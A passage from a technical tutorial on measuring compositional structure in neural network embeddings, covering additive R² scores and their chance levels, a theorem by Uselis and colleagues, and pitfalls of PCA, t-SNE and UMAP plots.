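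The additive code has an R² of 1. In the conjunctive code, each object has a squared error of 0.25 and a squared distance of 0.75 from the mean, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 2/3. Anyone who didn't know that the code shares no parts would take this for substantial structure.

We can calculate this chance level for any grid. Suppose there are k factors with n values each, and each of the N = nᵏ combinations has its own axis. On each axis, one combination has the value 1 and the rest have 0. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 1 − 1/N on each axis, and so to N − 1 across all N axes.

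For the part that an additive model explains, we can treat the values on one axis as a list of N numbers. The model replaces this list with the closest one that is a sum of one number per factor value. Lists of that kind form a space with 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. The original lists are N perpendicular unit vectors, and when we project such a set onto a space, the squared lengths of the projections add up to the number of dimensions. One of those dimensions belongs to the overall mean, which leaves k(n − 1). The chance level is therefore

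R² = k(n − 1) / (nᵏ − 1)

Independent random vectors have the same R² on average. If the factors have different numbers of values, k(n − 1) becomes the sum of (nᵢ − 1) over the factors, and nᵏ becomes the product of the nᵢ.

A stricter version of the score leaves out one combination at a time. The evaluator fits the part vectors on the other combinations by least squares, predicts the missing embedding, and compares the squared error with that of predicting the mean of the other embeddings. If the red square is left out of the conjunctive code, the prediction is red circle + blue square − blue circle, or (0, 1, 1, −1). Its squared distance from the true embedding is 4, while the squared distance from the mean of the other three is 4/3. The score is therefore 1 − 4/(4/3) = −2, whereas the additive code still scores 1.

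| Grid | Conjunctive code, all combinations fitted | Conjunctive code, one left out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.67 | −2 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.40 | −0.67 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.18 | −0.22 |

The evaluator has to adjust the ordinary R² for grid size before comparing it across grids. The leave-one-out score is easier to interpret because a code with no shared parts always scores below zero. As with probes, the evaluator also has to say whether the held-out combination was absent from the network's training or only from the fitting of the part vectors.

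### What whitening and projection do to the score

Uselis and colleagues change the embeddings in two ways before calculating R². One is whitening, which finds the main directions of variation and rescales each to have the same variance. Without it, one large direction can dominate R². Suppose a network represents colour on one axis, with values of ±10, and the A/B grouping (the red square and blue circle against the other two) on a second axis, with values of ±1. No direction represents shape, but R² is 100/101, or 0.99, because colour accounts for almost all the variation. After whitening, both axes count equally and R² is 0.5. In an example from the paper, a representation with no information about the second factor scores 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after.

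Like standardizing each coordinate, whitening can also exaggerate a tiny departure from additivity. If the additive code again has a third coordinate of h for the red square and blue circle and −h for the other two objects, whitening lowers its R² to 2/3 even at h = 0.01. With only the whitened score, an evaluator could not tell this code from the conjunctive one.

The other change is to project the embeddings, because a large pretrained model encodes many things besides the factors in a test set, and variation in those would lower R². Uselis and colleagues train a linear probe for each factor and keep only the part of each embedding that is a linear combination of the probes' weight vectors.

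For the conjunctive code, this projection removes what the test should detect. Probes fitted on all four objects have weights proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1) for colour and (1, −1, 1, −1) for shape. The embeddings also vary in a third direction, (1, −1, −1, 1), which marks the A/B grouping and is the only reason the code isn't additive. Projection discards this direction and leaves the objects at (±1, ±1) up to scale. This is the additive code, so R² rises from 2/3 to 1.

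| h | Plain R² | Whitened | Projected, then whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 (conjunctive) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

This happens on larger grids too. A conjunctive code for 100 combinations would go from 0.18 to 1 if the probes had seen all 100. Uselis and colleagues prove that if every probe gives one fixed score when its value is present and another when it is absent, then some perfectly additive set of embeddings produces exactly the same probe scores.

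The effect depends on which combinations the probes were trained on. If we fit maximum-margin probes without the red square, they put no weight on the first axis. Projection then sends the red square to the origin and the other three objects to the corners of an equilateral triangle around it. R² is 2/3, the same as with no projection.

The paper's main text says the probes were trained on 10% of the combinations, but an appendix mentions 90%. Another appendix varies the share from 0.1% to 99.9% and shows that R² rises, levels off, and jumps only as the share approaches 100%, as we would expect from the toy code. So projection probably inflates the paper's scores very little at either 10% or 90%.

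Another check uses no fitted probes. For models that embed images and text in the same space, such as CLIP, the paper used the embeddings of captions like "A picture of a small object" as the probes, so no images were involved in choosing the directions. The test set had 3,243 pictures labelled with adjectives and nouns, with 80 words of each kind, so the chance level was 158/3,242, or about 0.05. A network with random weights scored below 0.1, and the trained models scored substantially higher.

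An evaluator who uses projection should fit the probes on about half of the combinations and report the plain R² next to the projected R².

### The theorem behind the score

Uselis and colleagues measure additivity because they proved that, when each factor has two values, linear classifiers can generalize perfectly and stably only if the embeddings are additive and the steps for different factors are perpendicular. "Stably" means that the classifiers give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they were trained on. With k factors, the permitted sets are either all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations (just over half), or all those made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single factor.

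When the objects vary only in colour and shape, both rules permit any three of the four objects. The theorem then describes the leave-one-out test with maximum-margin probes. The proof is easy to follow for the colour probe.

On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent moves towards the maximum-margin classifier. Since the probabilities must not depend on the training set, all four training sets must produce the same weights w and bias b. When the red square is missing, the red circle is the only red object left, so it must lie on the edge of the margin, where the score is 1. When the red circle is missing, the same is true of the red square. Both red objects therefore score exactly 1, and by the same argument both blue objects score exactly −1.

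The weights w of a maximum-margin classifier point along the shortest line between the two classes. In the set without the red square, this line starts at the red circle. A calculation with the shape probe's scores shows that it must end at the blue circle rather than between the two blue objects. The step from blue circle to red circle is therefore 2w/‖w‖². The step is the same for squares, so the code is additive. Changing an object's shape doesn't change its colour score, which stays at 1 or −1, so the shape step is perpendicular to w and therefore to the colour step.

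The conjunctive code fails the first requirement because its probe depends on which object is missing. The paper also proves the converse, that additive embeddings with perpendicular steps are enough for perfect and stable generalization under the same assumptions.

The theorem is a limited guide to regularized networks. It doesn't establish how additive the embeddings must be if the classifiers are merely good. It also treats the network as fixed and retrains only the classifiers, whereas a penalty changes the network. The paper tests the natural extension of the result to factors with more than two values but doesn't prove it. Stability is also essential. In sets of embeddings that the paper constructs without it, linear classifiers are perfectly accurate but R² ranges from 0.32 to 0.83.

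### What pretrained vision models score

Uselis and colleagues computed the R² scores given earlier, 0.4–0.6 for trained encoders and 0.12–0.42 for a network with random weights, on projected and whitened embeddings. The scores therefore describe only the part of the embedding that the probes use. The three test sets show rendered animals, simple shapes and real objects, and each has between 39,168 and 180,000 combinations. By the formula above, random vectors without projection would have an R² below 0.004 on all three. The untrained network scores far higher, presumably because similar images produce similar activations even with random weights. It is much harder to beat than chance, and on one dataset it scored about as high as the lowest trained models did overall.

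The paper also measured the angles between part vectors without projection, by subtracting each factor's mean and taking the absolute cosine between every pair of directions. For pairs from different factors, the average was 0.09–0.12 in trained models and 0.32 in the untrained one. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so the trained models are close to the right angles that the theorem requires. But random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, so near-perpendicular directions are not by themselves a sign of learned structure, and the more informative comparison is with the untrained network.

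The average absolute cosine within a factor was higher, at about 0.53–0.55, but this is partly a result of subtracting the mean. If a factor has two values, the subtraction leaves two opposite vectors, whose absolute cosine is 1. Three equally spaced values always give 0.5. An evaluator should therefore rely on the cosines between factors.

Models with a higher R² tended to be more accurate on unseen combinations on all three datasets, and for every share of training combinations from 0.1% to 99.9%, though the trend flattened where accuracy was close to its maximum. This suggests that additivity matters in practice, but the two measurements are not independent, because the same probe weights determine both the accuracy and the directions in which R² is calculated. Probes that fit noise will be less accurate on new combinations, and the noise will also enter the projection and lower R². Fitting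 one set of probes to measure accuracy and another, on different combinations, to calculate R² would help to separate the effects. The models also differ in size, training data and objective, any of which could affect both quantities. To test a regularizer, we need to measure the correlation among networks that differ only in λ.

The paper also examined the variation that the part vectors didn't explain. This variation was spread over many directions with none dominant, which the paper interprets as a lack of structure. But a conjunctive code would leave the same pattern. On a 10 × 10 grid, for example, its residual is spread evenly over 81 directions. The pattern therefore doesn't rule out that the network has memorized something about each combination.

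In a separate experiment without a network, Uselis and colleagues optimised the embeddings directly, along with linear classifiers for each factor, using ordinary classification losses. R² was at least 0.7 in most settings. Some of this is automatic, since R² is always 1 with a single factor and 0.67 by chance on a 2 × 2 grid, but chance is close to zero on large grids. Training on labels for every factor can therefore make embeddings fairly additive without a regularization penalty, which is a strong reason to include the unregularized network in every comparison.

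### Structure that addition misses

A low additive score can also be a false negative, for example when the representation depends on the order of the parts. Suppose a scene has two squares, each red or blue, and the network represents it by the number 2 × (left colour) + (right colour), with red as 1 and blue as −1. The four scenes have the values 3 (both red), 1 (red left, blue right), −1 (blue left, red right) and −3 (both blue). If we allow only one number for red and one for blue, their sum is the same in either order, so the best fit predicts 0 for both mixed scenes. R² is still as high as 0.9, even though the fit cannot tell the two mixed scenes apart.

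One fix is for the composition function to treat the two places differently, as Aθ + Bθ′ does. Another is for the evaluator to make "colour of the left square" and "colour of the right square" separate factors, and then ordinary addition fits exactly. The matrices help only when the same part can appear in more than one place. On a grid where each part has a fixed place, such as colour first and shape second, Aθ + Bθ′ is no more expressive than ordinary addition, because Aη(red) is just another vector for red.

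Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, tested how well different measures of compositionality work when a phrase's meaning is not just the sum of its parts. A "blue circle" is both blue and a circle, but a "good cook" need not be a good person. They call the first kind of meaning trivially compositional and the second non-trivially compositional. They wrote nine artificial languages for 25 colours and 25 shapes. One was trivially compositional, six were non-trivially compositional, with features such as negation and context dependence, and two had no structure.

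Of seven measures, only TRE with Aθ + Bθ′ gave high scores to all six non-trivial languages. Most of the others scored them largely as non-compositional. One measure trained a network to understand messages about some combinations and tested it on others, and it also gave most of the non-trivial languages low scores. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the receiving network may not have had enough capacity. If so, the network can fail on new combinations because of its own limits, even when the language is regular.

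Multiplication is a harder case, and the conjunctive code shows why. Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (1, 0) and circle (0, 1), and let ∗ be the outer product, which multiplies each number in the first vector by each number in the second:

(a, b) ∗ (c, d) = (ac, ad, bc, bd)

Then red ∗ square is (1, 0, 0, 0), red ∗ circle is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the two blue objects also get the correct vectors. With this ∗, the conjunctive code has a TRE of 0. It also passes a held-out test, because the vectors for the parts can be worked out from any three objects and correctly predict the fourth. The code is therefore compositional by Andreas's definition, although its additive R² equals the chance level.

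The distinction between the two toy codes still matters, because the result depends on the order of the axes. If we swap the first two axes, red square becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) and red circle becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). The red objects now require "square" to be a multiple of (0, 1), while the blue ones still require (1, 0), so no part vectors fit. Only 4 of the 24 possible orders work. On a 4 × 4 grid, only 576 of about 21 trillion orders work, so a network's embeddings would be very unlikely to fit this fixed rule by accident.

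The evidence disappears if ∗ can learn to rearrange the axes. If ∗ takes the outer product and multiplies it by a learned matrix, then with the part vectors above, each column of the matrix is the embedding of one object. This is again a lookup table, which can fit any four embeddings perfectly. It can't predict the embeddings of held-out combinations, because the fit doesn't constrain the column for a missing object.

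The evaluator should choose the composition operator ∗ to match the penalty. If the regularizer rewards additivity, a low additive score means the regularizer has failed, even if the embeddings are regular in some other way. If the penalty uses a learned operator, as homomorphism error does, the evaluator can compare that operator with plain addition on the same held-out combinations. An operator that outperforms addition only on the combinations used to fit it has probably memorized them.

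## Plotting embeddings with principal component analysis

A score such as R² reduces a grid of embeddings to one number. A plot can show where each combination lies and which ones break the pattern, so researchers often publish one beside the score or instead of it. Embeddings can have a thousand coordinates, so researchers have to choose two directions to plot. They usually use principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

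### From the covariance matrix to the plot

For N embeddings, PCA has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean embedding from every embedding, and write the results as the rows of a matrix X.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / N, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v that satisfy Cv = λv. Sort them by λ, the variance of the embeddings along v.
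4. Plot each centred embedding x at the point (x · v₁, x · v₂).

The eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, are the principal components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, define the first as the direction with the greatest variance, and each later one as the direction with the greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. The plot shows a share (λ₁ + λ₂) / Σλ of the total variance. For example, if we stretch the additive code so that colour takes the values ±2 and shape ±1, their variances are 4 and 1. The first component is colour, with 80% of the variance, and the second is shape, with 20%.

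The components do not always match the factors so well, because they have to be at right angles and the directions for colour and shape may not be. In the slanted code from the discussion of parallelism, with circles at (±1, 0) and squares at (2, 1) and (4, 1), the first component explains 98% of the variance and mixes colour with shape. PCA also uses only the covariance matrix. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three sets of points that have identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, several overlapping clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

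PCA is suited to checking for additivity because it is a linear projection, so the difference between two plotted points is the projection of the difference between their embeddings. If the step from blue to red is the same vector for squares and for circles, the two plotted steps are also the same, and the four objects form a parallelogram (or a line, if the plane is badly chosen). Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP may not preserve this. On a 4 × 4 grid, an additive code appears as four copies of the same four-point figure, one per colour, shifted but not rotated or stretched. The copies form a regular grid only if the values of each factor lie roughly along a line, which is more likely for sizes than for shapes.

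The reverse does not hold. An additive code always gives a parallelogram, but so can other codes.

### Making a plot that can fail

As with R², the evaluator should first average the embeddings of each combination's images. Here, averaging keeps lighting or background from determining the axes. Adding the embeddings of some individual images to the finished plot is useful because averages hide how much neighbouring combinations overlap.

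The next step is to fit the mean and axes on some combinations and project the others onto those axes. Suppose we leave the red square out of the toy codes. In the additive code, its projection lands exactly on the fourth corner of the plotted square. In the conjunctive code, the other three objects form an equilateral triangle, and two components capture 100% of their variance. The red square projects to the middle of that triangle, although its true position is 1.15 away from the plane. This error can't be detected from the three fitted points alone. On the 4 × 4 grid, the evaluator can fit the axes on the eight training combinations and then project the four test combinations.

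One two-dimensional plot is not enough for more than two factors. Uselis and colleagues prove that linear probes can read k factors correctly from every combination only if the embeddings have at least k dimensions. With three factors of two values each, the probes' boundaries are three straight lines in the plot, which divide it into at most seven regions, one too few for the eight combinations. The evaluator should therefore hold some factors fixed at values chosen in advance and vary the rest.

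Plots of networks trained with and without the penalty need comparable axes. *Topological Data Analysis for Particulate Gels* (2024) fitted one PCA to the data from all its simulations, so they shared the same axes. This works if all the data share the same coordinates, as they roughly do for copies of one network saved close together in training. But unit 17 of one network has no particular relation to unit 17 of a separately trained network. For separately trained networks, it is better to run PCA on each and align one plot with the other using only rotation, reflection and a single change of scale. Some alignment is necessary anyway, because the sign of a component is arbitrary and two components with similar variances can swap places. A general linear map would be too flexible, since it could flatten a tetrahedron into a square.

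Every plot should include the share of variance it shows, and the chance level for that share depends on the number of combinations. A conjunctive code for N combinations has N − 1 equal variances, so any two components show 2/(N − 1) of the total, which is 67% for four combinations and 13% for 16. An additive code can also have a low share. If it places four colours equally far apart and four shapes the same distance apart, it has six equal variances, and a two-component plot shows only a third of the total.

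### DINOv3 on coloured shapes

Uselis and colleagues used PCA to illustrate their theorem with DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. The images came from dSprites, a collection of simple figures that vary in shape, orientation, horizontal and vertical position, size and colour.

In a plot of all the combinations, changing the shape moved the points in a nearly constant direction. Changing the vertical position did too, and the two directions were close to perpendicular. For another plot, the researchers kept only images of squares at a single height and ran PCA again. Horizontal position, size and colour (from orange to blue) each varied along a nearly constant direction, and the points formed a grid-like pattern.

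This is what approximate additivity would look like, and the paper's scores partly support that reading. The low cosines between part vectors of different factors (0.09–0.12) are consistent with the near-perpendicular directions. But the additive R² of 0.4–0.6 means that sums of part vectors miss about half of the measured variation, which would be hard to guess from a tidy grid. Both ranges cover all the trained models, so DINOv3's plots could be better or worse than average.

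The paper also measured how many dimensions the values of each factor occupy. Ordered factors such as position needed at most four components, and often two or fewer, while discrete factors needed more. This helps explain why the grid is so visible for position and size.

For each pair of factors, Uselis and colleagues also averaged the embeddings that shared a value, then plotted every image's projection onto the space spanned by those averages. The points again formed a grid, but this time the axes depended on the labels.

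### A square from a tetrahedron

Any two of the four objects in the conjunctive code are √2 apart, so they are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The covariance matrix has three eigenvalues of 1/4 and one of 0. The variance is therefore the same in every direction inside the tetrahedron, so PCA doesn't determine a unique plane, and the one that the software returns depends on details such as rounding. All the possible planes show two thirds of the variance, but the plot could be a triangle with a point in the middle, if we look straight down on a corner, or a square, if we look along the line between the midpoints of two opposite edges.

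Axes computed from the factor averages always give the square. The average red object is (½, ½, 0, 0) and the average blue object is (0, 0, ½, ½), so the colour axis is their difference, (½, ½, −½, −½). The same calculation gives a shape axis of (½, −½, ½, −½). These are the directions of the colour and shape probes that made the conjunctive code look additive in the projected R². The plot therefore shows the additive code again at half its size, with the objects at (±½, ±½).

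The conjunctive code would still give a perfect square if we swapped the labels of the two red objects or shuffled the labels in any other way. With the additive code, the swap puts the average "square" and the average "circle" both at (0, 0), so there is no shape axis and the plot collapses to a line.

Larger conjunctive codes also give perfect grids, and independent random vectors nearly do if they have enough dimensions. If M combinations share each value and the embeddings have D dimensions, the gap between the groups for two values, measured along the line between their averages, is about √(2D/M) times the scatter within each group. With D = 1,000, the gap is 22 times the scatter when M = 4, so the grid looks perfect, but only 0.6 times the scatter when M = 5,000, so the groups blur together.

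A grid on axes chosen using the labels is therefore very weak evidence when there are few combinations. It is stronger evidence for a dataset as large as dSprites, where random vectors probably would not produce a clear grid. With a small grid, an evaluator can calculate the averages from some combinations and plot only the others.

### Structure outside the plotted plane

A plot can also fail to show a departure from additivity. The earlier example added a third coordinate to the additive code, equal to h for the red square and the blue circle and −h for the other two objects. Whenever h is below 1, the third coordinate has the smallest variance, so PCA leaves it out and the plot is the same perfect square as for the purely additive code. At h = 0.9, a colour probe trained on squares was right on only 61% of circles, but the only change in the PCA results would be the share of variance captured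 by the plot, which would fall from 100% to 71%.

When h is above 1, the first axis separates the red square and blue circle from the red circle and blue square. If colour is on the second axis, the four points still form a rectangle, but the red square is now diagonally opposite the blue square. Drawing lines between objects that differ in one factor makes this easy to see, because the two lines that join objects differing in colour cross when they should be parallel.

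A network can have compositional structure that the plot does not show. Suppose that brightness varies with a standard deviation of 10 and orientation with one of 5, while colour and shape are coded at ±1 on two other axes. The code for colour and shape is perfectly additive, but the first two components explain 98% of the variance and contain neither factor. Bonner Lab's neuroscience tutorial *Dealing with noisy data* makes the general point that a component's variance need not indicate whether it is signal or noise. Averaging the embeddings for each combination of colour and shape removes brightness and orientation if they vary independently of those factors. If the plot is still uninformative, the evaluator can look at later components and check whether they order the combinations in the same way on a second set of images.

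### Phantom oscillations

Some factors, such as position, size or number, have values with a natural order. If neighbouring values have similar embeddings, PCA tends to produce smooth waves even when nothing in the data is periodic. Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) named the effect and demonstrated it on signals that are smooth or slightly shifted in time or space.

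The clearest case is a random walk, which has no structure except that each point is one random step from the last. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a long walk of n steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps. At step t, the position along component k is proportional to

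cos(πkt / n)

and component k explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Points far apart in the walk differ the most, so the first component runs steadily from one end to the other. The second has to be uncorrelated with the first, so it goes down and comes back up. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the two components is a neat parabola.

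Small shifts can have a similar effect. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all carry one signal z(t), but with slightly different delays τᵢ. Neuron i then has the response

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The delays add the signal's rate of change, z′(t), as a second component, although there is still only one signal.

PCA plots of a network's progress are especially prone to misleading patterns. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein ran PCA on the weights of two image classifiers during training and found that the components' variances resembled those of a random walk with drift. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) therefore warns that turning points in such a plot need independent support, and relies on those in its own plot only because they agreed with changes in the loss on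 unfamiliar data. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* describes a pattern across a model's layers in which one component grew with depth and another peaked in the middle. The pattern looked meaningful until the blogger ran PCA on a random walk and saw a similar one. A reader commented that turning points sometimes do mark the middle of a real development, so resemblance to a random walk doesn't prove that a pattern is meaningless.

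In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The embeddings of these numbers formed a helix when plotted on their first three principal components. The researchers had to address the objection that, because the numbers are ordered, PCA could have produced the waves in this curve even if the embeddings did not oscillate.

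They gave two reasons to think otherwise. One was that the network kept most of its accuracy with only the first k components of its activations, for a fairly small k. To test this, they projected the activations onto those components, set the rest to zero, converted the result back and passed it through the remaining layers. The leading components therefore carry useful information, but so would those of any smooth, ordered set of embeddings. In the random walk, for example, 12 components hold about 95% of the variance.

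Their other reason is more convincing. In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and the slowest waves explain the most variance. But the first two components of the proton embeddings separated even numbers from odd ones. That alternation is the fastest oscillation possible on whole numbers, so a phantom would put it among the last components. A helix also needs two components with the same frequency to make its circular turns. (The mathematical fit to the helix is weaker evidence, because Kitouni and colleagues fitted it to "the visually most helix-like portion" of the plots.)

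Smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar embeddings, can also create a grid. For example, a 3 × 3 board could be represented by one unit for each position, with each unit also responding to neighbouring positions. Each response is a horizontal number times a vertical number, both taken from the matrix with rows (3, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 3). The first two components arrange the nine positions in a square grid and explain 69% of the variance, even though every unit stands for a combination of row and column. Nearly a quarter of the variance depends on particular combinations of row and column, and none of it appears in the plot. Position and size in the DINOv3 plots are also ordered factors, so smoothness may account for some of that grid.

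### Checking a plot

Shuffling the labels is a quick test for axes that depend on them. For every shuffle, the evaluator should repeat the whole procedure, including the averages and the choice of axes, and record the share of variance in the plotted plane. Swapping the two red labels reduces this share from 100% to 50% for the additive code but leaves it at 67% for the conjunctive code. *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for studying networks of neurons, also reruns its full analysis on each shuffled data set. It treats 50 shuffles as enough for screening but not for a strong claim, because the p-value cannot fall below 1/51.

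If the axes come from PCA alone, shuffling the labels doesn't move the points and only changes which ones the lines connect. The evaluator can then compare how parallel the plotted steps are under the real labels and under shuffled ones. For ordered factors, this comparison is too easy to pass, because shuffling also destroys the smoothness that creates phantom patterns. For recordings over time, CANNs shifts each neuron's activity in time by a different amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning. This keeps each neuron's activity as smooth as before but removes the coordination between neurons, so a pattern that survives the shuffle probably comes from smoothness.

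| Check | Additive code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| Axes from the factor averages | Square | Square |
| The same after swapping the two red labels | Line | Square |
| Red square projected onto axes fitted without it | Fourth corner | Middle of the other three |
| Variance outside the plane | None | One third |

The same plot is also needed for the unregularized, sham-penalty and untrained networks, at the same layer and with the same factors fixed. Someone who doesn't know which network produced each plot can judge them more fairly, particularly if the differences are small.

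Finally, the evaluator should measure what lies outside the plotted plane. For a centred embedding x, the share left out is

1 − [(x · v₁)² + (x · v₂)²] / ‖x‖²

Reporting each combination's distance from the plotted plane can reveal a held-out object that looks correctly placed in the plot but is far from the plane. The variation outside the plane may still be additive, so it helps to fit part vectors to it as well. On the 3 × 3 board, 31% of the variance is outside the plane. Part vectors for rows and columns account for 8 percentage points of that, and the other 24 (after rounding) are the departure from additivity.

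## Plotting embeddings with t-SNE and UMAP

A PCA plot leaves out everything outside its plane. Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, use the distances between embeddings in all dimensions instead of projecting onto a plane. They move points around on the page until each one is near the points whose embeddings are closest to its own. The plots often show neat clusters, but they mainly show which embeddings are neighbours and can exaggerate how separate the groups are, so a cluster for every colour may not mean that the regularizer succeeded.

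### How t-SNE places the points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It starts by working out how much each embedding counts as a neighbour of each other one. For the embedding xᵢ, the affinity of xⱼ is

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where k runs over all the other embeddings. The affinities for each i add up to 1, and the closest embeddings get the largest shares.

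The width σᵢ determines how far the neighbourhood reaches. The user doesn't set it directly but chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count. If H is the entropy of the affinities in bits, the perplexity is 2ᴴ, so 30 equal neighbours give a perplexity of 30. t-SNE adjusts σᵢ separately for each point until it reaches the chosen value, which makes σᵢ small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. It then averages the two directions, so that each pair has a single affinity:

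pᵢⱼ = [p(j | i) + p(i | j)] / 2n

On the page, where the points are at y₁, …, yₙ, the affinities have a different form:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This function has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly with distance. At a distance of 3, 1/(1 + 9) is 0.1, while exp(−9) is about 0.0001. The slow decline helps because a point in a high-dimensional space can have many more neighbours at a moderate distance than will fit around it on a page. The heavy tail lets t-SNE put these neighbours further away without reducing their affinities too much.

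Finally, t-SNE moves the points by gradient descent to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of affinities:

KL = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 adds 0.23 to this sum, but a pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 lowers it by 0.02. Separating true neighbours therefore raises the sum substantially, while placing non-neighbours together affects it mostly by reducing the affinity left for other pairs. The sum has many local minima, so the result also depends on where the points start.

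In the additive code, for example, objects that differ in one factor have a squared distance of 4, and objects that differ in both have a squared distance of 8. With a perplexity of 2.9, σ is about 1.83, and each object has an affinity of 0.39 with the two objects that share one factor with it and 0.22 with the object that shares neither. A square with sides of about 2.1 reproduces these affinities exactly, so the KL divergence is 0, the lowest possible value.

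### How UMAP differs

McInnes and Healy (2018), in *UMAP*, introduced a related method whose full name is Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection. As *An Analytical Survey on Recent Trends in High Dimensional Data Visualization* (2021) describes it, UMAP first builds a weighted graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. The usual weight of the link from i to its neighbour j is

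w(j | i) = exp(−max(0, dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / sᵢ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the embeddings and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP chooses sᵢ so that the weights add up to log₂ k. If the weights in the two directions are a and b, the link gets the combined weight a + b − ab.

UMAP's objective is also different. It compares each weight w with a weight v calculated from the plot, using the cross-entropy

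Σ [w log(w / v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − v))]

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other points apart. t-SNE's repulsion comes instead from the denominator of qᵢⱼ, which makes the affinities in the plot add up to 1.

### Neighbours without directions

Both methods use only the distances between embeddings, so the plot's horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning. The map from embeddings to the plot is also nonlinear and doesn't preserve parallelism, so two identical steps from blue to red can have different lengths and directions in the plot. Cluster sizes are unreliable because both methods adapt the neighbourhood width to the local density. Distances between clusters are unreliable because almost all the affinity is between close neighbours. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* notes that several earlier papers warned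 against interpreting these distances.

Suppose we plot 100 images of each of the 16 combinations in the 4 × 4 grid, with a perplexity of 30. If the images of each combination are close together and the combinations are far apart, nearly all of an image's neighbours show the same combination. Additive and conjunctive codes then both produce 16 separate clusters, and the arrangement of the clusters on the page depends mostly on the starting positions.

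If the islands merge, the plot can suggest which factor mostly determines each image's neighbours. Four islands, each with one colour and all four shapes, would suggest that changing the colour moves an embedding further than changing the shape. A linear probe may still be able to read the shape. Suppose that squares are centred at 1 and circles at −1 on one axis, and that images scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of 1,000 dimensions. With enough training images, a linear probe can read the shape with 98% accuracy. But a difference in shape adds only 4 to a squared distance that averages 500 and varies with a standard deviation of 22, so each image's neighbours will be a mix of squares and circles.

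### One plot from many sets of embeddings

The main theoretical criticism of t-SNE starts from the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the output unchanged, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. The constant multiplies the top and bottom of p(j | i) by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Multiplying all the distances by a constant has no effect either, because σᵢ adjusts to match.

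This is a serious problem for testing compositionality. One way to add C to every squared distance is to give each object its own extra axis and a coordinate of √(C/2) on it, which amounts to adding a conjunctive code to the embeddings. If we do this to the additive code with coordinates of 10, the squared distances go from 4 and 8 to 204 and 208. The additive R² falls from 1 to 0.68, barely above the chance level of 0.67, but the t-SNE plot is still the same square. (The result is exact when each combination is plotted as one point. With several images of each, the extra axes add nothing to the distances within a combination, so they only make the islands more distinct.)

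Bergam and colleagues use the same property to show that we can't tell from a t-SNE plot how strongly the data are clustered. They measure clustering with the silhouette score. For a point whose average distance is a to its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b). The average over all points is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 when there is hardly any separation. They prove that for any dataset with a well-defined score, there is an "impostor" dataset that has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity, but whose score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original. A perfectly clustered plot, with a score of 1, can therefore come from data with a score barely above 0.

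They also built an impostor dataset for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells with 50 measurements each. They shrank the squared distances between cells, added 1 to all of them, and found points with those new distances. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets were almost indistinguishable, although the impostor's cells were all nearly the same distance apart. The impostor kept the order of the distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours as before. Its plot therefore showed correctly which cells were near each other, but not how much nearer they were than other cells.

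Adding the same constant to every squared distance between points doesn't change t-SNE's output. This is no longer exactly true when researchers first reduce the data with PCA, as they often do. But in experiments with 1,000 points from two clusters, Bergam and colleagues still found similar plots for inputs with very different amounts of clustering.

UMAP also gave qualitatively similar plots for the real cells and the impostor, though the clusters moved. This is probably because UMAP subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, which removes a constant added to the plain distances but only approximately removes a constant added to the squared distances. Bergam and colleagues call their UMAP experiments preliminary and prove no results about UMAP.

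### When all the distances are nearly equal

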